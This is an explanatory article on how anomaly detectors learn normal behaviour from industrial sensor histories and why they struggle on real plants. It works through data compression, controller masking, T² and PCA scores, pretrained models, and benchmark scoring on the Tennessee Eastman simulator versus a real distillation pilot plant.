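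The problem may be shrinking. Storage is much cheaper than it was in 2004, and Siang and colleagues report that many plants have since switched compression off, although the older years in their archives may still be compressed. Some companies, however, now filter more. An offshore drilling operator in Bregenzer's presentation sends data ashore by satellite, and about 87 per cent of the signals in its pilot study originally had no filtering. After the pilot, about 98 per cent had improved settings, and the onshore archive stored 94 per cent less data. If a model's training data spanned such a change, the noise in hundreds of signals would shift on a single day even though only a table of settings had changed.

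Compression is easy to detect. On a straight line, every reading lies midway between its neighbours, so y(i+1) − 2y(i) + y(i−1) equals zero, which is rare in real measurements. Thornhill and colleagues count the zeros to estimate how many readings the historian has filled in. An engineer could run the same check on every signal before training a model.

*The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (2025) shows why the check is worth running. Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues, who work at the oil company Saudi Aramco, applied swinging-door compression to artificial signals of 1,000 readings each, which kept 32 readings of a temperature and 331 of a vibration. They reported that compression reduced the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by 8 per cent, and that overly aggressive compression hid 35 per cent of brief anomalies. Yet several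 forecasting models, including plain linear regression, predicted the compressed temperature much better than the original, probably because straight segments are easy to predict, as Thornhill and colleagues had already pointed out. A developer who judges a model by its forecasting error could therefore conclude that compression had improved the data.

### What never reaches the logs

The historian leaves out much of what operators hear, smell and say. Paper-makers at Frogmore would lick a sheet and judge from how it absorbed the spittle whether it had the right sizing, the treatment that controls how paper takes up liquid. Krebs reports that after mills enclosed their machines for safety and to save energy, workers could no longer touch the moving paper, but the noise of the vacuum and the smell of chlorine remained important sources of information.

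Instruments can miss even the hazards they are installed to detect. According to HSE's *Acoustic leak detection*, a circular from Britain's workplace safety regulator, conventional gas detectors have a detection efficiency of 65 per cent, based on records of actual hydrocarbon releases. Gas has to reach the detector in a high enough concentration to trigger it, and in the open air it often doesn't. A field operator who smells gas beside a flange may therefore have noticed a leak that isn't in any log. The circular concerns an alternative, sensors that detect the sound of a leak, so a plant could record some of the cues its logs lack.

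The logs don't record conversations either, and a field round leaves a trace only if someone then acts through the control system. For the leaking tank in Brazil, complete logs would have included the falling level and whatever the crew did about it, but not the phone call that connected the two.

The largest gap in the records is observation that leads to no action. If an operator studies a trend for two minutes and decides that it is harmless, the audit trail has no entry for it because the operator changed nothing. The operator in the earlier invented example dismissed thousands of harmless oddities, and the logs would contain none of those decisions. They would look the same whether he had dismissed each oddity for a good reason or had not been watching at all.

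Making operators write down readings would not close this gap. In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on the work automation leaves to people, Bainbridge (1983) points out that a person can copy a number onto a log sheet without taking it in.

Siang and colleagues describe one useful exception, a switch with which operators accept or reject each laboratory result before the control system uses it. A rejection records that an experienced person did not believe the result, which is close to the skill of spotting false values that Perby stressed. The plant stores each decision with its time.

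### When the evidence moves to the valve

The records can also mislead by showing a normal temperature while the equipment is deteriorating, as with the scaled heating coil. Suppose deposits build up in a steam-heated exchanger whose controller keeps the outlet at 150 °C. Over six weeks, the outlet stays on target while the steam valve goes from 50 to 58 per cent open. The temperature alarms, set at 145 and 155 °C, never sound. At that rate, the valve would not be fully open for about another seven months.

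All the evidence is in the valve position, and it survives swinging-door compression well because that method keeps slow trends. The trend is harder for a person to see because the position rises by only about a fifth of a percentage point a day. An operator who checks it every shift notices no change from one day to the next, but a colleague returning from two weeks' leave would find it almost three points higher. A model can compare today's position with that of any day in the archive, which gives it an advantage over an operator who relies on memory.

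Bainbridge described this effect more than forty years ago, writing that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against it, so that the trend becomes apparent only when it is beyond control. She proposed that the automatic system also watch for unusual movements of the variables. *Detection of Intermittent Faults Based on an Optimally Weighted Moving Average T^2* (2020) shows the same masking in a simulated reactor. The controller immediately adjusts the cooling-water temperature to compensate for disturbances in the feed temperature that would otherwise warm or cool the reactor.

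Some faults leave hardly any trace in a plant's records. In the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use to compare detectors, one fault is a sudden change in feed temperature. The control system compensates for it so completely that *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) treats the plant as running normally and counts any alert as a false alarm. An operator might still want to know why the temperature changed.

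Control also reverses correlations in the logs. Siang and colleagues retell an example from a distillation column, where returning more condensed liquid to the top (reflux) makes the product purer. But the controller and the operators both add reflux when purity drops, so in the logs high reflux goes with low purity. A detector that only has to recognise the plant's usual pattern can use this reversed correlation. It will give the wrong answer if someone uses it to work out how to raise purity, and it may raise a false alert when the crew switches the loop to manual and the pattern changes. Data historians usually store whether a loop is in automatic or manual mode, so a developer can at least give the detector that information.

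Fluctuations around the target also provide evidence. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) argues that a controlled system tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches instability, and that this holds across very different systems. The system's readings typically wander further from the target and take longer to return, while their average stays the same. Unlike the warning from the creeping valve, this kind is easily lost when the archive is compressed.

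### Where no model can succeed

If a fault leaves the logs with exactly the same probability distribution as normal running, any detector that relies on those logs will raise alerts equally often in both cases. To catch 90 per cent of such faults, it would also have to raise an alert in 90 per cent of normal periods. A larger model or more years of the same data would not help.

The distribution covers whole histories. A valve at 54 per cent is unremarkable by itself, but a steady three-week rise to that position is notable. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (2026) makes the general point that two conditions may overlap at any one moment and still separate over time, because their differences accumulate.

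A standard measure of how far apart two distributions p and q lie is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = ∫ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] dx.

*Entropy production and Kullback-Leibler divergence between stationary trajectories of discrete systems* (2012), a physics paper, describes several properties of the Kullback-Leibler divergence D between two distributions, p and q. D is zero only if p and q are identical. Over a long run of n independent readings, the probability of mistaking one distribution for the other shrinks roughly as e^(−nD). The two are harder to tell apart when an observer sees only some of the variables. By the same reasoning, compression and averaging can reduce the divergence or leave it unchanged, but no processing of the stored data can increase it.

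Plant records may capture a cue indirectly if its cause also changes something that an instrument measures. Steve Fuller explained that wet pulp made the suction boxes at Frogmore louder because the vacuum had to work harder. On a machine with a pressure gauge on the suction line, or a power meter on the vacuum pump, the historian would probably record the same event without a microphone. A small leak that an operator can smell is less likely to show up. If ten kilograms an hour escape from a pipe that carries a hundred tonnes an hour, the flow falls by 0.01%, well within a good flow meter's tolerance of about 1%.

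Detecting that something is wrong also takes less evidence than identifying the fault. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) defines a fault's diagnosability as the distance between the readings it should produce and the closest readings that any other explanation would produce. When that distance is zero, at least one wrong explanation fits as well as the right one. If the true fault is not on the list of candidates, a standard Bayesian method may still assign a high probability to one of the listed faults.

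Diagnosability in this sense depends on what the controls are doing, which operators can change. In Brazil, for example, the technician advised raising the reactor's power. If the oscillation had continued at the higher flow, the crew would have had good reason to think it was real. A model that only reads the logs can't make such a change, so it gets more informative data only if the plant's state happens to change or someone changes it.

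### How many readings a small change needs

In the extreme case, a fault leaves the distribution of the records unchanged. Usually it changes the records a little, and a detector needs enough readings to be sure of the change. *Data-Driven Observability Analysis for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Massiani, Buisson-Fenet and colleagues, 2023) estimates from a system's output how much data it takes to distinguish two of its states, and uses that estimate to compare sensor configurations. A plant could in principle make the same comparison before buying a new instrument.

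In *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio*, Penacho Riveiros, Barreau and Bastianello (2026) derive a formula for the difficult case where control keeps every average constant and only the fluctuations change. They assume a linear system with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Their detector compares two models of the plant. For each reading, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to that reading. It then adds up these logarithms and uses the total to choose between the models.

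With a single variable, one model might have the normal variance and the other a variance larger by a fraction g. If the plant is in fact normal, each reading adds about g²/4 to the correct model's lead on average, but with a standard deviation of about g/√2, so a single reading says almost nothing. After N independent readings the expected lead has grown to Ng²/4, while its standard deviation has grown only to g√(N/2). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that the wrong model is ahead:

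error rate ≈ Φ(−g√N / 2√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

An error rate of 1 per cent requires the expression in brackets to equal −2.33. If the variance has risen by a tenth, so that g = 0.1, N is about 4,300 readings, or 36 hours at one reading every 30 seconds. This is a very small change, equivalent to a temperature that used to stray from its target by 1 °C now straying by 1.05 °C. Halving g would quadruple the wait, because N is inversely proportional to the square of g.

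These figures assume that each reading is independent of the last, which is seldom true in a process plant. A large tank of hot water cannot change temperature quickly, so a reading taken 30 seconds after another largely repeats it. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues consider a variable whose correlation with its earlier values shrinks by a factor λ at each step. The expected lead stays the same, but the correlation makes that lead less certain. The number of readings needed rises by a factor of (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²), which is about 9.5 when λ = 0.9.

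| Rise in variance | Independent readings for 1% error | Time at one reading per 30 seconds | Time if λ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 17,300 | 6 days | 57 days |
| 10% | 4,300 | 36 hours | 14 days |
| 20% | 1,100 | 9 hours | 3.6 days |

Faster sampling would hardly help such a detector. If the plant sampled the same temperature every 10 seconds, successive readings would resemble each other even more, with λ at about 0.97. The detector would then need roughly 123,000 readings, which would still take 14 days to collect. An engineer also can't recover readings lost to compression by querying the historian for values at 30-second intervals. The query returns 4,300 rows for 36 hours, but if the historian kept one reading in ten, only about 430 of those rows are measurements.

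A Kalman filter can remove the correlation by predicting each reading from the earlier ones and passing on only the prediction error, but this does not necessarily make a fault easier to find. In the team's simulation of a machine with rising friction, a detector that used the Kalman filter performed poorly. A filter tuned to make the fault visible did much better, although its average squared prediction error was twice as large. The most accurate model of the plant may therefore not produce the best detector.

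How easily a fault can be detected also depends on where it is. The team also simulated a double pendulum that a controller balances upright, and calculated how strongly different faults would disturb the measured angles. By their figures, detecting extra friction in the first joint would take about 66 times as many readings as detecting the same amount in the second.

If the power plant with 8,000 signals tested each of them this way every 36 hours, an error rate of 1 per cent would produce about 80 false alerts each time. To reduce that to one, the detector would need about 10,700 independent readings of each signal, which would take nearly four days to collect.

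The creeping steam valve is much easier to detect because its average position changes. After a week it has opened by 1.3 percentage points. If its position normally varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 50 independent readings are enough to tell the two positions apart with 1 per cent error. Even with λ = 0.9, collecting enough data takes under eight hours. But as with the heating coil, harmless changes such as a colder feed would also open the valve, so a model must first learn its normal position under each set of conditions.

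## Learning normal behaviour from sensor histories

Serious faults are rare, and plants seldom label the ones they have had, so most detectors learn from normal running alone. An engineer fits a model to readings from a period when the plant ran well, and the detector raises an alert when new readings no longer fit the model. It can react to a fault that has never happened before, provided the fault changes the readings enough. But if the engineer chooses a period that wasn't normal, the detector will learn to treat abnormal readings as normal.

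### Building a detector step by step

The engineer first picks a stretch of the archive in which, as far as anyone knows, nothing was wrong. She fits a model to it, scores how badly each reading fits, and sets a threshold that few of the normal readings exceed. Chen and Jiang (2025), in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring*, take the threshold directly from the upper end of the normal scores. The engineer then scores each new reading in the same way.

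*OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents on a simulated reactor and distillation column, includes a complete detector of this kind. Every half minute, the detector reads 34 measurements and the outputs of eight controllers. Its normal data are 3,040 samples from about 25 hours of simulated running, with disturbances and periods at 70 and 85 per cent of full throughput deliberately included. It raises an alert only after three consecutive samples above a threshold. If one normal sample in a hundred crossed the threshold independently of the others, three in a row would all cross it one time in a million, but false alerts will be more common than that because successive readings resemble each other.

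The controller outputs are included for the same reason the steam valve mattered in the heated tank. When the cooling water in the simulation warmed by 3 °C, the column pressure moved by no more than 0.011 bar, while the cooling-water valve opened from about 60 to 69 per cent.

### Two sensors that disagree

Suppose a pipe has a flow meter at each end. An engineer standardises each signal by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from normal running, so a reading of +1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above average. In normal running the two readings rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95.

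One day the upstream meter reads +1.5 and the downstream meter reads −1.5. Neither reading is unusual by itself, since about 13 per cent of normal readings lie at least that far from the average. But when the upstream meter reads +1.5, the downstream meter normally reads about +1.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. A reading of −1.5 is more than nine of these smaller standard deviations below that.

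Hotelling's T², named after the statistician Harold Hotelling, turns this into a single score. If z is the list of standardised readings and R the table of their normal correlations, then

T² = zᵀ R⁻¹ z.

For two sensors with correlation ρ this becomes

T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

The reading (+1.5, −1.5) scores 8.775 / 0.0975 = 90, and the reading (+1.5, +1.5) scores 0.225 / 0.0975, or about 2.3. If the normal readings follow a bell curve, 99 per cent of them score below about 9.2. The detector therefore raises an alert when one meter is somewhat high and the other somewhat low, but not when both are somewhat high. No single-sensor alarm would sound in either case.

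*Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts* shows the same effect with less convenient numbers, using a textbook data set of two related measurements in 20 groups of four. Two of the groups stay within the limits when each measurement has its own chart but exceed the limit on the T² chart. Separate charts also produce more false alerts as their number grows, as with the power plant's 8,000 signals. Widening their limits would fix that but make the charts even slower to react to a real change.

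*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) notes that T² is insensitive to small shifts, which matters for detecting drift. Statisticians developed charts that accumulate or average successive readings to address this weakness. Suppose a fault raises the average T² of the two meters from 2 to 3, far below the limit of 9.2. If the detector instead calculates T² from the average of 16 independent readings, the same fault raises the average T² from 2 to 18, but the detector has to wait for all 16 readings.

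### Principal component analysis

T² becomes unstable when there are hundreds of signals and many are near-copies of each other. If two sensors differed only by rounding, a rounding error would get a huge score because it would be a large departure from their usual agreement. Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids this by separating the main patterns in the data from the small variations left over.

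PCA finds the direction in which the standardised normal readings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on until there are as many directions as signals. Each direction pⱼ has a variance λⱼ. The engineer keeps the first a directions, which usually account for most of the variation. For a new reading z, the detector calculates how far it lies along each direction, tⱼ = pⱼ·z, and then two scores:

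T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + tₐ²/λₐ

SPE = ‖z − (t₁p₁ + … + tₐpₐ)‖².

T² now covers only the retained directions. SPE, the squared prediction error, is the squared distance between the reading and the closest point the retained directions can produce. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes T² as tracking variation of a known kind and SPE as responding to events that break the learned correlations.

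For the two flow meters, the main direction is "both up or both down", with a variance of 1.95, and the other is "one up, one down", with a variance of 0.05. If the engineer keeps only the main direction, the scores are as follows.

| Reading | T² with both directions (99% limit 9.2) | T² with one direction (99% limit 6.6) | SPE (99% limit 0.33) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (+1.5, +1.5) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
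| (+1.5, −1.5) | 90 | 0 | 4.5 |
| (+4, +4) | 16.4 | 16.4 | 0 |

Once the detector drops the minor direction, the disagreement between the meters shows up in SPE instead of T². Engineers therefore chart both, as *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends. The last row shows a reading that is extreme but consistent, such as an unusually high load on a healthy pipe.

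The detector in *OperAItor* keeps 23 of its 42 directions, which account for 95.6 per cent of the variation. The theoretical 99 per cent limit for T² is 42.1, but the training data include disturbances and do not follow a bell curve, so the detector uses 67.9, the limit that 99 per cent of those data met. It also divides T² and SPE among the signals to show an operator where to look. In the flow-meter example, each meter accounts for exactly half of the SPE, so the split does not show which one is wrong.

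PCA also assumes that the main patterns are straight lines. Flow through a valve, for example, follows a curve because it rises with the square root of the pressure drop. In *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning*, Tas and del Castillo (2025) point out that processes with feedback loops often don't produce straight-line patterns. They also object that engineers set the limits for T² and SPE separately and rarely account for the two charts' combined rate of false alerts. Many engineers, they add, ignore the correlation between successive readings and so underestimate how often the detector will raise a false alert.

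Chen and Jiang use standard fixes for these limitations. They pass the readings through a large set of randomly chosen cosine functions before applying PCA, so that it can capture curved relationships as well as straight-line ones. They also give the model the last few readings along with the current one, so it can learn patterns over time, such as a level that normally follows a flow with a two-minute delay.

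### Rebuilding, forecasting and linking the signals

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) describes one, trained on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, that reduces 52 signals to 32 numbers. Engineers train it on normal data only, so it should rebuild normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The score is the squared rebuilding error, which corresponds to SPE in PCA. Islam and Carden set the threshold so that 5 per cent of normal samples exceed it. With a sample every three minutes, that is about 24 false alerts a day.

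An autoencoder can fit curved relationships that PCA can't, but a plain one has no counterpart to T². It may rebuild the reading (+4, +4) almost perfectly, because the two meters agree. This one also takes in one sample at a time, so it has no information about their order. A valve that starts swinging back and forth through positions it has often held before will look normal at every instant.

Forecasting models do use the order of readings, predicting the next one from recent ones and scoring the difference between prediction and measurement. This works well for sudden changes but badly for slow ones, because the recent readings already contain the drift. The steam valve on the fouled exchanger opened by about 0.19 percentage points a day, or 0.00013 points a minute, so a forecast that starts from the valve's last position will be almost exactly right every minute for months. The model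 can detect the drift only if it predicts the valve position mainly from other signals, such as the feed temperature and flow.

Graph models are designed to capture the links between sensors. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that treats each sensor as a point in a network and learns which other sensors help to predict it. The model forecasts each signal from the last 15 readings of that signal and its neighbours. It then divides each forecasting error by the normal spread of errors for that sensor and uses the largest result as the anomaly score for the whole plant.

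Taking the largest error helps when one instrument is far off, but it can miss a fault that shifts many signals slightly. If forty unrelated signals are each 1.5 standard deviations from their expected values, the largest error is an unremarkable 1.5. T², which in this case is the sum of the squared errors, is 90, above its 99 per cent limit of about 64.

### Pretrained models

Engineers have to fit each of these detectors to normal data from the plant it will monitor. Time-series models pretrained on huge collections of signals from many fields might avoid this step. Results from 2026 are mostly discouraging, at least when researchers use the models without adapting them.

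*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) applied Google's TimesFM to recordings of 51 signals from SWaT, a water treatment testbed in Singapore. The recordings cover seven days of normal running and four days with attacks on the plant. TimesFM forecast each signal separately from its last 100 readings. The forecasting error jumped when an attack began and again when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between, because once all 100 readings came from the attack, the model forecast the attack accurately.

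The team measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of abnormal readings caught. The forecasting detector scored close to zero, even though the team chose the threshold that worked best on the test data. A second version, which fed TimesFM's internal representations into a standard outlier detector, scored 0.480. A plain PCA detector has a published score of 0.833 on the same testbed. PCA did better because it compares every reading with one fixed model of normal operation, so an abnormal state still counts as abnormal however long it lasts.

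Uray and colleagues suggest using such models to find the moment of change. That could help with a sudden fault, where an operator only needs an alert at the start, but a drift has no single moment of change. They also note that another system, ChronosAD, reportedly did well with a different pretrained model, and they can't yet explain why the results differ. Further training on the plant's own data might also change the result.

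*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, 2026) reports a similar result on simulated aircraft engines that wear out. It measures the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen worn-engine window above a randomly chosen healthy one. This was 0.731 for MOMENT, a pretrained model, and 0.957 for a tiny autoencoder fitted to healthy engines. On sound recordings of factory pumps, MOMENT scored 0.550 and a classical method scored 0.694, so neither did especially well at detecting the kind of cue operators say they hear. The pretrained forecasters did slightly better than the other methods only on data from electricity meters in buildings, where the researchers had inserted the anomalies themselves.

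None of these tests used a refinery or a chemical plant, but Uray and colleagues' explanation does not depend on the kind of plant. A model that adapts to its most recent data is a poor choice for catching slow drift.

### Faults inside the normal period

Engineers rarely know that a stretch of plant history is free of faults. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) says that real deployments routinely violate the assumption that this data is fault-free, for instance through sensor glitches. The history may also contain faults that nobody noticed at the time, which are the kind the detector is supposed to catch.

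A modest amount of contamination in the training data can make a detector miss a fault. Suppose that one flow meter was faulty for a tenth of the supposedly normal period, and during that time the pair gave readings scattered around (+1.5, −1.5). The model then learns that the meters sometimes disagree, and the T² of a (+1.5, −1.5) reading drops from 90 to about 8, just under the limit.

Drift in the training data can similarly make abnormal readings look normal. When the exchanger was clean, its steam valve averaged 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and over six weeks it crept up to 58. If the engineer trains on the clean period, a reading of 60 per cent is five standard deviations out. If she trains on those six weeks, the average becomes 54 and the standard deviation about 3.1, so the same reading is only about two standard deviations out and raises no alert.

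The usual remedy is to fit the model, remove outliers from the training data and fit it again. In the worked example from *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts*, removing the two odd groups narrowed the limits enough for a third to fall outside. An engineer who keeps removing outliers can discard legitimate operation along with the faults, and the chapter advises finding the cause of each outlier. Shift notes and the people who were on duty would help. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) instead proposes leaving the flawed model unchanged and correcting its scores afterwards with a separate source of evidence. The method doesn't require knowing how much of the training data was bad, but it does require evidence that is better than the model's.

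### Changes of product, load and age

A plant's normal operation also changes. A refinery switches crude oils, a power station drops to half load at night, and a chemical plant starts making a different grade. In *Beware of the state*, which describes a product from the automation company ABB, Tan, Hollender and colleagues point out that identical data can be normal in one operating state and a fault in another. A detector trained on one state will flag the next one continuously. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) predicts particular trouble in pilot plants, where researchers change the conditions on purpose and a detector has to tell an experiment from a fault.

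Training one model on every state can hide faults. For example, a valve might normally sit at 30 per cent at half load and 60 per cent at full load, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each case. If the plant spends equal time at both loads, the combined data have an average of 45 and a standard deviation of about 15. A valve stuck at 45 per cent during full load is then 7.5 standard deviations below its normal full-load position, but exactly at the average of a simple combined model.

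Islam and Carden measured this effect on the Tennessee Eastman simulation, using three product mixes. They trained one autoencoder on all three mixes and a separate one on each. When the simulated plant changed product without any signal to the detector, the separate models detected the change every time. In the worst case, the combined model detected only two of nine changes.

That test favours the separate models. The combined model had learned that all three products were normal, so it was arguably right to flag nothing. It had no information that the plant should have been making a different product. Ordinary faults give a fairer comparison, and there the gain was smaller, with the average F1 score rising from 0.464 to 0.532. Each separate model also needs a reliable label for the current product. ABB's software finds operating states automatically by grouping similar stretches of history,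 then trains a model for each important state. When new data match none of the known states, it starts retraining. Somebody still has to decide whether the plant has entered a new state or developed a new fault.

Ageing is harder to handle because the plant doesn't change on a particular date. Catalysts lose activity and sensors degrade, and Islam and Carden leave both to future work. A common method is to refit the model regularly to a moving window of recent data. With a two-week window, the slowly opening steam valve stays only about 1.3 points, or 0.6 of a standard deviation, above its recent average, so the detector would not raise an alert until the valve was fully open. A window long enough to detect the fouling would also raise alerts about a catalyst ageing on schedule, unless the engineer gives the model the catalyst's age.

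### Adding what the plant already has on paper

A plant already has information that a detector usually lacks, such as product labels and catalyst ages. Lee and colleagues tested two more kinds, both taken from the process diagram: which sensors belong to the same stage, and which stages are next to each other. Their model has one network of links that it learns freely, a second restricted to sensors in the same stage, and a third restricted to neighbouring stages.

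On SWaT, the two restricted networks raised the F1 score from 0.777 to 0.823 by catching 72 per cent of the abnormal readings instead of 64, with slightly more false alerts. On a larger water distribution testbed with 127 sensors, the score rose from 0.592 to 0.649.

One of the attacks kept a valve from opening while a filter was being cleaned. A second valve in the same stage normally moves in step with it. The model that was given the link between the two valves made much larger errors in predicting the second valve, which revealed the mismatch. The model that had to learn every link from data missed it, although the two valves are strongly correlated in normal operation.

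These gains are moderate, and the team chose thresholds that maximised the F1 score. The test events were deliberate attacks, so the study doesn't show that process diagrams help with slow drift. Still, copying sensor groups from a drawing takes little effort.

### Unusual readings and important ones

A T² of 90 means that a reading is very rare in normal running, but it does not measure how serious the consequences could be. The score measures each departure in units of normal variation, so a trivial change in a very steady signal scores high. If an oil temperature normally varies by 0.05 °C, a shift of half a degree scores 100 and may be harmless. A reactor pressure that normally varies by 0.2 bar can rise 0.4 bar towards its relief valve's set pressure and score only 4.

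Common events can matter too. If a pump has tripped every fortnight for years and the crew has always restarted it, the trips are part of the normal data, and a detector trained on that data will classify the next trip as normal. A tired operator might also treat it as routine, but a good operator will eventually ask for the pump to be repaired.

*OperAItor* adds a measure of urgency. It estimates roughly how long a signal will take to reach its alarm or safety limit by dividing the remaining distance by the current rate of change. For example, the steam valve at 58 per cent is four standard deviations from its clean position, which is very unusual, but at its present rate it will not be fully open for about seven months. An operator would therefore ask for the exchanger to be cleaned at the next convenient shutdown. The calculation works only for signals with a known limit and a steady trend,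 and *OperAItor* presents it as a short-term indicator, not a validated prediction.

The score also doesn't distinguish a harmless cause from a serious one, which was the hard part of the job for the nuclear operators. When the two flow meters disagree, the pipe may be leaking or a meter may have drifted. T² is 90 in both cases, but an operator would shut the line for a leak and write a work order for a drifted meter.

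## How detectors perform on real plants and on simulators

Most published detector scores come from one simulated chemical plant, and they are high. In 2026 a German group ran 30 detectors on that simulator and on a small real distillation plant. The average F1 score was 0.86 on the simulator and 0.53 on the real plant. The simulator's faults are unusually easy to detect, and the standard scoring method gives poor detectors inflated scores.

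### The Tennessee Eastman process

Companies rarely publish readings from their plants because the data would reveal their operating methods. In 1993 Downs and Vogel published the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation modelled on a real plant, and researchers have tested detectors on it ever since. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, cite a review in which only 12 per cent of the methods had been applied to real industrial data.

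In the simulation, four gases react to form two liquid products and a by-product, which the plant then condenses, separates and purifies. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* uses the standard data, which include 20 faults. Training runs last 25 hours and test runs last 48, both sampled every three minutes.

Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, tested 27 neural-network detectors on this plant. All had F1 scores between 0.907 and 0.970. One was an untrained network, whose internal settings were still random. It ranked in the upper middle of the group with a score of 0.9333, and seven trained networks matched that score to four decimal places.

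An untrained network can pass this test, so the test must be easy. Every fault in the standard data lasts until the end of the run, and several are sudden steps. In the supporting information for their 2026 paper, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues plot the pressure during one of these faults, and the change is easy to see without a neural network. The pressure looks normal for about 170 samples, then drops sharply, overshoots, oscillates and settles around a new level.

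The standard simulation also has only one operating point and a simple control system, and researchers have been tuning their detectors on the same few faults for years. It does include some harder cases, such as the slow drift in reaction speed and the sticking cooling-water valve listed in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026). The extended version that Islam and Carden used can also switch between product mixes.

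### What an F1 score measures

Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are abnormal. Recall is the share of abnormal samples that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 250 of 1,000 samples are abnormal and a detector flags 200, of which 150 are correct, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67.

A useful comparison is a detector that raises an alarm at every sample. It catches everything, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share p of samples that are abnormal. Its score is therefore

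F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

In a working plant where 1 per cent of samples are abnormal, a permanent alarm would score 0.02. But test data contain far more faults. In the simulated run with the pressure drop, the fault is visible in about 790 of the 960 samples, so a permanent alarm would score about 0.90. Hartung and colleagues count the whole run as faulty, which would raise the score to 1.

The same formula may explain why eight detectors tied at 0.9333. An alarm that is always on scores exactly 0.9333 when seven-eighths of the samples are abnormal, so the untrained network and the seven detectors that matched it may have been flagging nearly every sample.

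Papers also calculate F1 in different ways, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. One common variant counts an entire fault as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. According to *Position* (2024), a critique of how researchers test these detectors, random guesses can beat the leading methods under that rule, and the score for random guessing approaches 1 as the faults get longer.

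### Thirty detectors on a pilot plant

The real plant in the 2026 comparison is on the Technical University of Munich's campus in Straubing. It separates liquids by boiling point in two distillation columns, 7 and 5 centimetres across, and has a capacity of about five tonnes a year. The university's researchers ran it with water, a butanol-water mixture, and a reacting mixture that yields a fuel additive. Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues, in *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies*, describe 28 runs totalling about 630 hours, with a reading every 30 seconds.

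Some faults arose on their own, and the team caused many others on purpose. They partly closed the feed valve to imitate a clogged pipe, and reopened it once the liquid level at the bottom of the column had dropped too far. They also loosened the pipes to a level gauge to imitate a faulty instrument.

Readings at Straubing also fluctuate during normal operation. The feed pump has no automatic flow control, so the feed rate varies slightly, and the flows calculated from weighing scales have meaningless spikes. Hartung and colleagues note that some behaviour an outsider would think wrong is normal for the plant. Knowing what to ignore was also a large part of the nuclear operators' skill.

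The group gave each of the 30 detectors (26 deep-learning and four classical) up to 24 hours of computing time per dataset. The table's third column is the score of a permanent alarm, calculated with the formula above.

| Liquid in the plant | Abnormal share of test samples | F1 of a permanent alarm | Average F1 of the 30 detectors | Best F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water | 25% | 0.40 | 0.428 | 0.531 |
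| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.58 | 0.538 | 0.624 |
| Fuel additive mixture | 36% | 0.53 | 0.629 | 0.718 |

The average F1 across the three datasets was 0.532, compared with 0.859 on the simulator. On the butanol data, the average detector did worse than an alarm that is always on, and on the water data it did only slightly better.

That comparison is rough, because the group's F1 counts stretches of time instead of single samples. A flagged stretch earns credit for overlapping a real fault but loses some if it covers several. A permanent alarm would cover every fault in a run, so the third column probably overstates its score. Still, nobody would want to run a plant with a detector that is hard to distinguish from a permanent alarm.

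The results are similar for a second measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision over all possible thresholds. The 30 detectors averaged 0.361 on the three datasets, compared with 0.906 on the simulator. A detector that scored samples at random would get roughly the share of samples that are abnormal, which averages 0.34 across those three datasets. The group adjusted this measure for stretches of time too, so the same caution applies.

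Detectors' performance on the simulator was also a poor predictor of their performance on the plant. A forecasting network had the best average F1 at Straubing but ranked 28th out of 30 on the simulator.

### Why the scores fall

Hartung and colleagues give three causes. Real faults develop gradually, so their early signs lie within normal variation. Controllers hide the faults by adjusting the manipulated variables, as with the fouled heat exchanger. The pilot plant's sensors also have noise of 0.5 to 2 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent in the simulation.

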